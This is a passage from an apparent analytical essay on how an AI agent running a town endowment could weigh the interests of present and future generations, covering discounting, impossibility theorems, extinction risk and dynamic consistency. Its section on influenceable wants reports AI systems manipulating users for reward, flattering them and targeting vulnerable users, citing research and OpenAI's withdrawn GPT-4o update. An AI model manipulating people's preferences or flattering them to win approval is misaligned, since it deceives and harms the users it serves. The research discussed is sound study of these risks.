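The proof pairs each generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using up all the fractions. For any real number *r* between 0 and 1, let stream *r* have a 1 for every generation whose fraction is below *r*, and a 0 for the rest. Changing one of those 0s to a 1 raises the stream's score, by strong Pareto, which leaves a gap between the old score and the new one. For any larger number *s*, stream *s* has a 1 wherever stream *r* does, and infinitely many more. If stream *r*'s extra 1 falls where stream *s* has a 0, the agent can swap it to a place where stream *s* has a 1 and stream *r* has a 0, and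 finite anonymity keeps the score the same. Stream *s* is still better than stream *r* with its extra 1, by strong Pareto, so stream *s*'s gap lies entirely above stream *r*'s. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own separate gap. But each gap contains a different fraction, and there are fewer fractions than real numbers, so the scoring function cannot exist.

Peter Diamond had published a related theorem in 1965, about rankings rather than scores. He proved that when utilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity. Continuity means that the ranking doesn't jump when every generation's utility changes by no more than some tiny amount. Diamond's theorem also follows from Basu and Mitra's, because with a continuous ranking the agent could score each stream by the constant level of utility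 that would be equally good if every generation had it.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking exists if continuity is dropped, but William Zame later showed that nobody can explicitly describe one, so a designer could not program an agent to use it. A designer could instead program a partial ranking, such as one that prefers a stream if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This rule ranks B above A, but it can't rank 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, … against 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …, because the lead keeps changing.

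None of this affects an endowment with a closing date, because a plain sum satisfies all of these axioms when the number of generations is finite. Barrett and Schmidt cite estimates that Earth could sustain human life for another 500 million to 1.3 billion years, which is still finite. The theorems are a problem mainly for an agent whose model of the future has no last generation.

### Giving the far future some weight of its own

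Many economic models have no last generation, and they usually give up finite anonymity by giving later generations smaller and smaller weights. As the objection about first-period dictatorship showed, the generations up to some date then outweigh all later ones. These early generations have even more power over particular choices than that objection implies.

Suppose the first generation has a weight of 0.01 and each later one has 99% of the weight of the one before, so the weights add up to 1. The first 459 generations then have about 99% of the total weight. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and one plan's weighted total is 0.02 higher than another's, changing the utilities of generations after the 459th cannot reverse the ranking. The largest possible change would be to move all of those generations from 1 to 0 under the better plan and from 0 to 1 under the other, which would reduce the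 lead by slightly less than 0.02. A smaller lead has a later cut-off, but there is a cut-off for any lead above zero.

Graciela Chichilnisky called this a dictatorship of the present in *An Axiomatic Approach to Sustainable Development* (1996). She also wanted to avoid a dictatorship of the future, in which only the endless later part of a stream counts. Her rule combines the two:

V = θ × (weighted sum) + (1 − θ) × (long-run utility)

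Here, θ is a number between 0 and 1, and long-run utility is the level at which the stream settles, if it settles. The table applies the rule with θ set to 0.5 and the weights above.

| Plan | Weighted sum | Long-run utility | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for 459 generations, then 0 forever | 0.99 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 0 for 459 generations, then 1 forever | 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 |

The rule satisfies strong Pareto but not finite anonymity, since it still gives the first generation more weight than the hundredth. It may also fail to identify a best plan. Suppose each generation has 0.5 unless the town begins a great project, which leaves the next hundred generations with 0 and everybody after them with 1. The weighted sum is 0.37 if the project begins now, rises the longer the town waits, and is 0.5 if the project never begins. The long-run part is 1 if the project ever begins and 0.5 if it doesn't.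 The total score is therefore 0.68 for beginning now, 0.73 for waiting a hundred generations, and higher for each longer wait, but only 0.5 for never beginning. An agent that reconsidered in each generation would postpone the project forever, much as the work-and-play agent postponed its building.

### The chance that nobody will be there

Even an agent that rejects pure time discounting can give later generations less weight because they may never exist. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 years and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change discounted utility at 0.1% a year for this reason.

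Discounting for this risk leads to different decisions from pure time discounting when the agent can affect the risk, because people in 3027 still have full weight if they exist. Suppose the agent could halve the risk for the next century, raising humanity's chance of surviving it from 90.5% to 95.1%. If the risk then returned to 0.1% a year, a surviving humanity could expect to last about another 1,000 years. The extra 4.6 percentage points would therefore add about 46 expected years of human life after 2127. An agent that discounted utility at 2% a year for time alone would count the first of those years at 13% of its value and later ones at less.

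The agent probably doesn't know the risk, though. Suppose it thinks annual risks of 0.1% and 1% are equally likely. Humanity's average chance of survival is then 64% over a century and 18% over a millennium, equivalent to constant annual risks of about 0.45% and 0.17%. The effective discount rate falls over time, as it did when the agent averaged Owen's and Ruth's discount factors. But here the agent doesn't have to abandon its plans, because each year that humanity survives is evidence that the risk is low. After a century, the probability of the lower risk has risen from 50% to 71%, and with these new probabilities the agent ranks its remaining options as it did at the start.

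How bad extinction would be also depends on how the agent counts people who never exist. If it goes by total wellbeing, the loss includes all the worthwhile lives that would have followed. If it uses a critical level, future lives below that level count in favour of extinction, even if the people living them would be glad to be alive.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a planner who decides how much extinction risk to accept in return for faster growth from AI that can do all economically valuable work. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might prefer not to develop the AI if some risk remained. This conclusion can be reversed only if people's utility at a given time can rise without limit as they grow richer. Evidence from ordinary levels of wealth may not settle whether it can.

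Large numbers of possible people can also make tiny probabilities decisive. Barrett and Schmidt compare saving a hundred lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves a thousand lives on average, so an agent that maximises expected value takes it. Many people find that choice fanatical. Barrett and Schmidt think the worry is less serious for institutions than for individuals, because institutions have a better chance of making a difference. That may be true of a government, but a town endowment's chance is closer to an individual donor's.

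### Wants that the agent helps to create

Even if the agent knew who would exist, it would still need a standard for judging how well their lives went. Its choices will partly shape what these people want, which complicates the obvious standard of whether they get what they want. If the agent pays for festivals every year, children in the town will probably grow up to enjoy festivals, and by that standard it will have served them well.

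*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem for an AI system that serves one person. In one example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first exposure, which reduces his reward by 100 units, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gains 100 units from each further exposure. Over *n* steps the total is 100 × (*n* − 2), which is positive when *n* is greater than two. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's rewards, as he feels them at the time, will therefore convert him, and nothing in the mathematics shows that it shouldn't. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe influence that most people would welcome.

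They compare eight standards and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious. The table shows how five of them apply to Bob.

| Whose wants count | What the system does with Bob | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if it has only one step | Ignores everything he wanted before |
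| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep a conspiracy theorist as he was, even if he began to have doubts |
| Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve his wants |
| All those he could come to have | Does nothing | Often permits nothing else |

Of the other three standards, one limits the system to looking one step ahead, one forbids it to change how Bob's wants would have developed, and one picks a single set of wants as the correct one. Looking one step ahead isn't a reliable safeguard, because some kinds of influence bring immediate rewards. Clickbait, for example, gets attention right away even though it reduces trust later.

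Future residents are a harder case than Bob because they have no wants at the start for the agent to use. The agent also can't easily use what they would want if it did nothing, because growing up in a town with a large unspent endowment would shape their wants too. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be extended to the changing preferences of a whole society, but it would still need some inactive policy for comparison.

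Suppose for simplicity that the agent can leave the money in the bank, and that this counts as doing nothing. Festivals would produce residents who love festivals, and a library would produce residents who love reading. The table gives the value of each plan as judged by each set of tastes.

| Plan | Judged by festival lovers | Judged by readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Festivals | +5 | −4 |
| Library | −4 | +5 |
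| Flood wall | +2 | +2 |
| Leave the money in the bank | 0 | 0 |

If the agent judges each plan by the tastes that plan would produce, festivals and the library both score 5 and the flood wall scores 2. But those scores are no reason to prefer festivals to the library, or either of them to the wall, because the agent would be creating a taste and then counting its satisfaction as a benefit. Only the wall is better than doing nothing by both sets of tastes. Requiring every plan to meet that standard favours goods that people can use whatever they turn out to want, such as safety, clean water and savings. It would also stop the agent from ever building a library, however much good reading might do people, unless someone argued that readers' tastes were better.

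Later evidence suggests that the incentive Carroll and colleagues describe affects real models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned manipulative tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with the rest. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it too flattering, and said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. Both cases involve tactics that win approval within a conversation. An agent that shaped a generation's tastes over decades would be harder to catch, because it would have shaped the tastes of the people who could complain.

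### Speaking for people who are not there

Another approach is to have somebody argue on behalf of later generations. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested this at a Japanese university in *Negotiating with the future*. Students formed groups of three, each acting as one generation in a chain. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and decide how to split the one it chose. In the first generation, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. Choosing A cut both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged. In seven of the twelve chains, every group had a representative, a member told to negotiate on behalf of later groups. The representatives' own pay still came from their group's share.

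| | Without a representative | With a representative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups that chose B | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Ordinary members who favoured B in the end | 21 of 75 (28%) | 36 of 67 (54%) |
| Representatives who favoured B in the end | – | 23 of 33 (70%) |

The representatives seem to have persuaded others as well as changing their own position. Having a representative made the most difference in groups with at least one member who was not prosocial ("prosocial" means inclined to care about other people's outcomes and about equality). Of these groups, 13 of the 21 with a representative chose B, compared with none of the 9 without one. When all three members were prosocial, about half the groups chose B with or without a representative.

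The result is less certain than the percentages suggest, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not independent. Among the twelve groups that went first, five of the seven with a representative chose B, compared with one of the five without. This fits the overall result, but twelve groups are too few to settle the matter. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what the professors running the experiment seemed to want, and that participants could see the "future generation" in the waiting room.

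Related studies have tested other versions of the idea. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, had individuals decide alone in 36 situations. In one condition, participants first imagined belonging to the next generation and requested a choice from the present one, then returned to their own position and chose. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* applies the approach to a real policy question and attributes the effect to people's capacity to feel good about putting later generations ahead of short-term gains.

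Researchers have also used the method outside the laboratory. In Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, some residents took the role of future generations in discussions of local policy. According to the Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design*, they said in interviews six months later that they had been able to see the big picture and reconcile present and future interests. Their accounts show that they found the exercise worthwhile, but not that it led to better policy.

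In the laboratory, everyone knew that the next group would want more money, and that group would exist whatever anyone chose. The experiments therefore show that a representative can make people give more weight to an interest they already understand, but not that a representative can work out what people in 2150 will value or whether a larger population would be better than a smaller one.

Some governments have created permanent offices for a similar purpose. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. The commissioner opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. But the First Minister cited its cost as well as its environmental impact, so it is unclear how much the commissioner affected the decision. Comparing governments with and without such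 offices wouldn't easily show whether the offices make a difference, because governments that create one probably already care more about the future.

The offices also depend on the support of living politicians. Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 but didn't replace the first commissioner when the term ended in 2006. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations, who took office in 2008, but merged the post into its general ombudsman's office in 2012.

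## Whether an agent acting for many people must be dynamically consistent

A parliament that sets up an office for later generations and then lets it lapse has dropped a plan, and so has an agent that every year resets the weights it gives to people's interests. Whether this is a fault depends on whether an agent acting for many people must be dynamically consistent. A dynamically consistent agent cannot drop a plan when everything has gone as expected, but it can change course after a flood if its plan covered what to do in one.

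### What inconsistency costs

An inconsistent agent can waste its money, as the endowment's agent did when it hired an architect for a wing it later cancelled. Other people can also take its money. In Jackson and Yariv's household, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience 0.8, and the household adds up their discounted utilities with equal weights. Suppose the household holds a voucher that will give each of them 10 units of utility on Tuesday. A dealer has a voucher that will give each of them 15 units on Wednesday, and charges each of them 0.1 units per swap.

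| Day | Value of Tuesday voucher | Value of Wednesday voucher | What the household does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 13.00 | 13.35 | Pays 0.2 in total for the Wednesday voucher |
| Tuesday | 20.00 | 19.50 | Pays 0.2 in total to swap back |

The household ends up with the voucher it started with, and both members have paid twice. Patience wanted only the first swap and Constantine only the second, so neither would have made both trades alone. The dealer is exploiting the way the household combines their preferences.

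A household that foresaw this would refuse the first swap, but the dealer could still exploit it. Suppose the household starts with the Wednesday voucher, and on Monday the dealer offers to exchange it for the Tuesday voucher, free of charge, at any time the next day. The household knows that it will accept and that, by its Monday valuation, accepting will leave it 0.35 worse off. It would therefore pay the dealer 0.2 to withdraw the offer, and end up with its original voucher and 0.2 less than it had before the dealer made the offer.

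The household would avoid both losses if it changed the weights as if Monday's agreement still bound it. On Tuesday, Patience's weight would be 1.6 times Constantine's, and the household would keep the Wednesday voucher. Without such a rule, the dealer can take at most 0.35 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday, but can come back every week. The endowment's agent may be an easier target than a family, because residents will probably want it to publish how it makes decisions, and any contractor could then work out which plans it will abandon.

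Inconsistency also makes promises less credible. A builder who must buy a crane before starting the library will want to know that the work will last several years. In the work-and-play example, the agent sincerely plans to build every year from next year on, but anyone who knows its fixed weights can predict that it will hold another festival instead, so the builder will stay away or demand payment in advance.

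Consistent preferences do not guarantee credibility, though. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a government that would prefer nobody to live on a flood plain but would pay for flood defences if people lived there. People expect the defences, so they build houses there. The government's goals never change, but it would do better if it could commit to building no defences.

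These are practical reasons to avoid inconsistency, and an agent could decide that something else matters more. It may be reasonable to accept some wasted architects' fees if resetting the weights gives Sam a say in 2060. Showing that rationality requires consistency takes a different kind of argument.

### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond developed such an argument in the 1980s. It represents a decision problem as a tree, in which the agent chooses at some branching points and chance determines the outcome at others. Suppose an agent has a rule for choosing that applies to every possible tree, judges options only by their consequences, and at each point considers only what still lies ahead. Hammond proved that the agent's rule must satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which adding the same chance of a third option to two options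 never reverses their ranking.

To see why, suppose the endowment's agent prefers a pool to a festival, but prefers a coin toss between a festival and a park to a coin toss between a pool and a park. Consider two trees:

- In the first, the agent chooses between the two coin tosses at the start. It takes the one between a festival and a park.
- In the second, somebody tosses the coin before the agent chooses. On tails, the town gets a park. On heads, the agent chooses between a pool and a festival.

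In the second tree, if the coin lands heads, the agent can choose only between the pool and the festival, so it picks the pool. Before the toss, this gives it an even chance of a pool or a park. Both trees offered the same two lotteries, but the agent got a different one from each. A rule that looks only at consequences does not allow this. To avoid it, the agent has to rank the two lotteries in the same order as the pool and the festival.

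Harsanyi's and Pitis's theorems both assume that the aggregate ranking satisfies expected utility theory. If Hammond is right, an agent that plans rationally has to meet that assumption.

The words "every possible tree" introduce a second unrestricted domain. The first covers every set of preferences that people could have, and the second covers every sequence of choices and chance events that the agent could face. An agent that commits all its money in January, and never gets to choose again after a coin lands, will never face the second tree, so it could violate the independence axiom without going back on a plan. But a single tree of the second type can lead an agent with the preferences above to go back on its plan, and the agent may face one because anyone who loses a coin toss has a reason to ask it to choose again.

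### Diamond's coin and Machina's mother

Many critics reject Hammond's assumption that only what lies ahead matters. Their best-known example goes back to Peter Diamond's 1967 reply to Harsanyi. An official has one indivisible good to give to either of two people, who would benefit equally. If both people count equally, giving the good to either one has a total expected benefit of 1. Tossing a coin has the same total, with an expected benefit of 0.5 for each person. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives both people a fair chance.

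Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that a half-chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. Suppose, for illustration, that a chance *p* of the good is worth √*p* to each of two people. Tossing a coin to decide who gets it is then worth about 1.41 (0.71 + 0.71), while giving it outright to either person is worth 1. Ranking the coin toss above both gifts violates the independence axiom, under which a mixture of two equally good options cannot be better than both.

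*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Before the toss, Benjamin has her sign a statement of this preference. He loses, and as she is about to give Abigail the treat, he produces the statement and demands another toss. She replies, "You had your chance!" and refuses.

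Benjamin's argument relies on the same assumption as Hammond's. After the toss, the mother can still give the treat to Abigail, give it to Benjamin or toss a coin, as she could before. If only these options matter, and she preferred a toss then, she should prefer one now. But the same would be true after every later toss, so neither child would ever get the treat. If Benjamin can ask for one more toss when he loses, and Abigail cannot, his chance is 75% and hers is 25%. With the illustrative values above, these chances are worth about 1.37, less than the 1.41 from a single binding toss.

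The mother is dynamically consistent, because she planned to give Abigail the treat if Abigail won the coin toss, and she does so. But she gives up history independence, since she would have been just as happy to give the treat to Benjamin if she had not already tossed the coin. In Machina's view, the branch of the tree on which Benjamin would have won still matters, even though it can no longer happen. An agent that values fairness in Diamond's sense can therefore keep to its plans, but it can't ignore history.

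An agent could copy the mother with very little memory, because it only needs to record that it has held the toss and who won. The endowment's agent might give Owen a similar reply when it stops holding festivals because he has already had his. But the mother's reply is better justified, because the toss gave both children an equal chance, whereas Owen's weight falls because he was impatient.

### When keeping the plan has a price

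The mother loses nothing by refusing another toss, but Bradley and Stefánsson describe a case where keeping to a fair plan means giving up some utility. In a version for the endowment, the agent has one garden plot to allocate. It can give the plot to Ruth, who would get 1 unit of utility from it, or toss a coin between Owen and Mina. Organising the toss takes time, so the winner would get only 0.98. If chances have the values above, the toss is worth about 1.39 and giving the plot to Ruth is worth 1. But if Owen wins, the agent must then choose between 0.98 for him and 1 for Ruth, and an agent that looks only ahead would choose Ruth.

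| How the agent chooses | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Myopically, taking the best step at each moment | Tosses the coin, then gives the plot to Ruth |
| With foresight, treating its later choice as fixed | Gives the plot to Ruth at once |
| Resolutely, keeping to its original plan | Tosses the coin and gives the plot to the winner |

In a 1990 book, the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, the view that a rational agent can adopt a plan and later act on it because it is the plan, even if it would have chosen differently had it started from that later point. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think that rationality requires foresight. It is hard to see why an agent should follow a past plan when it now has a better option by its own standards.

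Bradley and Stefánsson reply that an agent that cares about chances has no better option, because giving the plot to Ruth would destroy the value of what the toss gave Owen and Mina. One way to understand this is that if the agent was always going to give the plot to Ruth, Owen and Mina never had a real chance. The agent can therefore foresee that it will have a reason to keep to the plan. This reply seems more convincing than an appeal to resolve alone, but it works only if chances matter in themselves and not just as a way of getting things.

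The same defence does not cover every violation of the independence axiom. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green". In each case, they choose the bet with a known chance of winning. Suppose they then learn that the ball is not green. Both decisions are now between red and black, so whichever colour they then prefer, they will want to abandon one of their plans. Changing their mind would not take away a fair chance that anyone had been promised, and Bradley and Stefánsson find no strong reason to let the past count here.

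Hill (2020) argues that this conflict results from a mistake in how theorists formalise dynamic consistency. In his view, the principle should apply to the contingencies a decision-maker plans for, not to those a theorist chooses. That would also weaken Hammond's argument, which depends on decision trees the agent may never have considered.

### Consistency across uncertain states

*Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) studies a large class of preferences that respect dominance, meaning that an option is better overall if it is better however the uncertainty turns out. The class includes many models of aversion to unknown chances. Zuber assumes that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. He proves that, under the strong Pareto principle, the aggregate ranking can belong to this class only if everyone follows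 expected utility theory and uses the same probabilities. The ranking then follows a weighted sum of individual utilities. Zuber notes that giving up dominance would allow Diamond's kind of fairness but raise the problem of time consistency, which Machina's mother solves by taking history into account.

Gonzalez and Huynh (2026), in *Consistency in collective decision-making under uncertainty*, instead assume that a single formula combines what any person would get in different possible states of the world. Their main axiom, aggregation consistency, requires that if the same options would be chosen in every state, they are also chosen before anyone knows the state.

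Together with some standard conditions, this also determines how to combine different people's utilities. Suppose a plan gives Ruth 9 units and Owen 1, and imagine a second state in which they swap places under every plan. A rule that ignores people's identities selects the same plans in both states. By the axiom, it must also select them before anyone knows which state they are in. Ruth and Owen then have identical prospects under each plan, so they agree about which is best, and the rule must select that plan. It therefore ranks plans by applying the same formula to people that it applies to states.

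For example, another plan might give Ruth and Owen 4 units each. If the formula averages their utilities, the first plan is better, as a utilitarian would say. If it takes the minimum, the second plan is better, because the worse-off person does better under it. If it averages the square roots of their utilities, the plans are equally good.

None of these rules favours tossing Diamond's coin. Once the coin has landed, an impartial rule ranks the result as equal to giving the treat to either child outright, so the axiom requires it to rank the toss itself as equally good beforehand. Gonzalez and Huynh describe their axiom as a form of time consistency, but Machina's mother violates it without abandoning a plan. Someone who shares her view of fairness can therefore reject the axiom and still value consistency.

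### How people choose for others

For Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, 60 people acted as planners for groups of three. The experimenters created differences in patience by giving members different exchange rates for coloured tokens. A member with a discount factor of 0.9, for example, got 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one, with the colours standing for successive periods. Planners made 38 choices, including this pair:

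| Choice | Pay from the earlier option | Pay from the later option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 105, 105 and 80 (total 290) | 32, 144 and 80 (total 256) |
| One period later | 21, 95 and 80 (total 196) | 6, 130 and 80 (total 216) |

A planner who cares only about total pay takes the earlier option in the first row and the later option in the second. More than a third of the planners made both of these choices. Across three such pairs, Jackson and Yariv classified three-quarters of the planners as present-biased. Only one planner, less than 2%, was time-consistent by their definition, which required matching choices in every pair. Someone choosing at random would meet that standard one time in eight, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the result. Just under a third acted as if they cared only about total pay, while the rest also gave some weight to inequality.

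Millner and Heal correctly object that these tasks tested stationarity. No planner chose a plan, saw the group receive its first payment, and then decided whether to continue. A planner who intended to keep every plan by adjusting the weights over time would still have made the choices that Jackson and Yariv count as inconsistent. Their study is good evidence that people who choose for a mixed group violate stationarity, but it does not estimate how often they abandon plans.

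Halevy's experiment with students in Vancouver shows how much this difference can matter. He asked them about a week's wait starting immediately, a week's wait starting in four weeks, and that second wait again once the four weeks had passed. These questions correspond to A, B and C about the festival and the library wing. In the table, a student's answers match if the student wanted the same extra amount for waiting to receive $100.

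| Answers that matched | Requirement satisfied | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C | All three | 41 |
| Only A and B | Stationarity | 25 |
| Only A and C | Time invariance | 12 |
| Only B and C | Dynamic consistency | 15 |
| None | None | 24 |

A test held on a single day can compare only A and B. It would have misclassified about a third of the 117 students, counting 25 who later changed their answers as consistent and 15 who did not as inconsistent. Fifty-six students were dynamically consistent if answers had to match exactly, and 70 were if answers within a dollar of each other counted as a match.

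Some students may have had good reasons for changing their choices. Of the 25 who took every immediate payment in either A or C, only 4 gave matching answers to those two questions, and Halevy suggests that a shortage of cash could explain this. A student who unexpectedly runs out of money has a reason to revise a plan. The students were also choosing only for themselves, so their answers are weak evidence of how people weigh one another's impatience.

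Household spending provides evidence about real groups. *Consume Now or Later?* (Adams, Cherchye and colleagues, 2014) tested whether any stable individual preferences could account for what households bought. In the working paper, allowing limited differences in patience within a household was enough to account for the choices of 98.4% of the sample. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the data covered a short period and it is easier to find preferences that fit a small number of purchases. The study also could not observe what the households had planned.

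### A better experiment

Combining Halevy's timing with Jackson and Yariv's groups would provide a direct test. Suppose a planner chooses for Constantine and Patience between 10 units for each of them and 15 units for each of them a day later. On Monday, the planner answers question A, where the earlier payment is due that day, and question B, where it is due on Tuesday. After the group has received its payments for Monday, the planner answers question C, which offers the same payments as B. Different ways of weighing the two members predict different answers:

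| How the planner weighs the members | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights every day | Earlier | Later | Earlier |
| Monday's weights still bind | Earlier | Later | Later |
| One discount factor of 0.65 for both | Earlier | Earlier | Earlier |

Some planners could return on Tuesday to the same group, and others to a new group with the same discount factors. Millner and Heal expect people to keep their plans for a fixed group but successive groups to reset the weights, so their account predicts that the two sets of planners will behave differently. The experimenters could also let chance decide how well each member did on Monday. A planner who follows Millner and Heal's rule would ignore this luck, whereas one who cares about inequality between lifetimes would try to make up for it.

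This experiment could show what planners do but not what the endowment's agent should do. Planners who abandoned their plans might be making a costly mistake, like the household that traded with the dealer, or they might believe that everyone deserves equal weight at each new decision. The experimenters could explain the cost and ask whether the planners wanted to change their answers. The planners' considered views would be some evidence about what is fair, but a majority can be wrong. Even if most mothers would toss the coin again, Abigail could reasonably complain that Benjamin had got two chances.

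## Where the assumptions fail in public policy and in AI systems

The planners in Jackson and Yariv's laboratory knew how patient each member of their group was because the experimenters had set the exchange rates. The endowment's agent doesn't have this information for most of its stakeholders. It also lacks agreed probabilities, a common scale for utility and an obvious date to count from, all of which the theorems assume.

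### Which preferences the agent has to accept

The agent faces only one set of preferences, but ruling out all the others doesn't remove the impossibility, because Ruth's and Owen's preferences alone produce the contradiction. Restricting which preferences people may have does help with some other problems, such as finding a strategyproof rule, under which nobody can ever do better by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that if people may have any preferences at all, classical results leave only random dictatorship, which follows the wishes of one person chosen by lottery. If everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features of an outcome, other rules are also strategyproof, including one that settles each question by a separate majority vote. But residents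 who value the same features can still discount them at different rates, so this restriction doesn't remove the conflict over time.

The designer could instead exclude particular people, such as the malicious or misinformed, but that would resolve the conflict only if everyone remaining had the same discount factor. Somebody would also have to decide whom to exclude. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that ideas about who counts as mentally ill have changed greatly over time, so current ones may be wrong. Elections routinely exclude children, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15.

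Correcting a mistaken preference seems better than excluding the person who has it. If Owen opposes a flood wall only because he misread a map, the agent can ask what he would want if he had read it correctly. Asking what he would want after ideal reflection is riskier. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children. If an agent adopted that conclusion, there would be no later generations for it to serve.

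### Preferences that do not fit the model

Harsanyi's and Pitis's theorems assume that everyone's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, but many people's choices violate it. In a 1979 study, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people two choices, based on an example by Maurice Allais:

- 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Here, 82% took the certain sum.
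- A 34% chance of 2,400, or a 33% chance of 2,500. Here, 83% took the chance of 2,500.

The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options. Under expected utility theory, removing it should not change anyone's preference. An agent that built a utility scale from people's answers to the first choice would mispredict many of their answers to the second. It could treat the pattern as an error and correct it, but then it would be aggregating preferences that people don't have.

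Language models don't fit the theory exactly either, because they choose responses at random, with some more likely than others. Pitis extends the impossibility theorem to them by treating the more likely response as the preferred one, but describes this as a practical step rather than one that rationality requires.

Discount factors may be harder to measure than attitudes to risk. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which estimated discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity, and attributes much of this variation to differences in how researchers measured the rates. Owen's factor of 0.5 corresponds to a rate of 100% a year and Ruth's 0.9 to about 11%, both well within that range. The difference between them could partly reflect the wording of the questions.

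Owen might also lie about his discount factor. If the weights agreed at the start still bind, his weight falls each year according to the discount factor he reports. If he claims to be as patient as Ruth, their weights stay equal and the agent holds a festival every year. Owen then gets 1.00, judged by his true discount factor, instead of the 0.50 he would get if he were honest, and Ruth gets nothing. The consistency theorems don't address this problem because they assume the agent already knows everyone's preferences.

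### Agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs

Philippe Mongin showed in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) that disagreement about probabilities causes much the same trouble as disagreement about delay. Suppose a plan makes a difference only if the river floods, in which case it gives Owen x₁ units of utility and Ruth x₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be their probabilities of a flood, and p the agent's. Adding up Owen's and Ruth's expected utilities gives

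w₁p₁x₁ + w₂p₂x₂

but if the agent adds up their utilities first and then applies its own probability, it gets

p(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

These can be equal for every such plan only if p₁ = p = p₂, just as Pitis's two calculations gave the same result only if everyone had the same discount factor. Mongin proved that if people's probabilities and utilities are both diverse enough, an aggregate that satisfies expected utility theory can respect unanimous preferences only by copying one person's preferences. Under the stronger Pareto principle, no such aggregate is possible.

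It is doubtful whether the agent should respect unanimity in these cases. Suppose the agent could move the library to the riverside. Owen favours the move because he thinks the chance of a flood is only 20% and looks forward to reading by the water. Ruth favours it because she thinks the chance is 80% and expects the insurance to pay for the new building she has always wanted.

| | Owen | Ruth | Total |
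| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the river floods | −12 | +10 | −2 |
| If it doesn't | +10 | −12 | −2 |
| Expected, by each person's own beliefs | +5.6 | +5.6 | |

Both want the move, but it lowers total utility by 2 whatever the river does. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler suggested in 2004 that an aggregate must follow a unanimous preference only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Under that rule, the agent could refuse to move the library, whereas the machine in Critch's theorem would carry out such a deal and give more weight to whoever forecast the river correctly.

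People can also disagree about delay because they disagree about facts. Perhaps Owen would have a discount factor of 0.9 if he were sure the town would survive, but he thinks it has only a 56% chance of surviving each year, which lowers his factor to about 0.5. If the true chance is 99.9%, correcting his belief raises his factor to about 0.9, and the conflict with Ruth almost disappears. So the agent should find out why people are impatient before it chooses between the views on whose patience should count.

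### Comparing utilities across generations

Even if everyone agreed on the facts, the agent would need a common scale to add up their utilities. Pitis notes that treating each period's decision-makers as a separate generation and aggregating their preferences assumes the generations' utilities are comparable.

A common convention is to give each person's worst available outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Halpern and colleagues use a similar assumption in their survey to report how much welfare can be lost when a language model learns from comparisons alone. Across generations, this convention hides large differences in how much people stand to gain. If medicine in 2150 can add fifty healthy years to a life, the person who receives them gets a utility of 1, and so does someone today who attends a festival, if that is their best available outcome.

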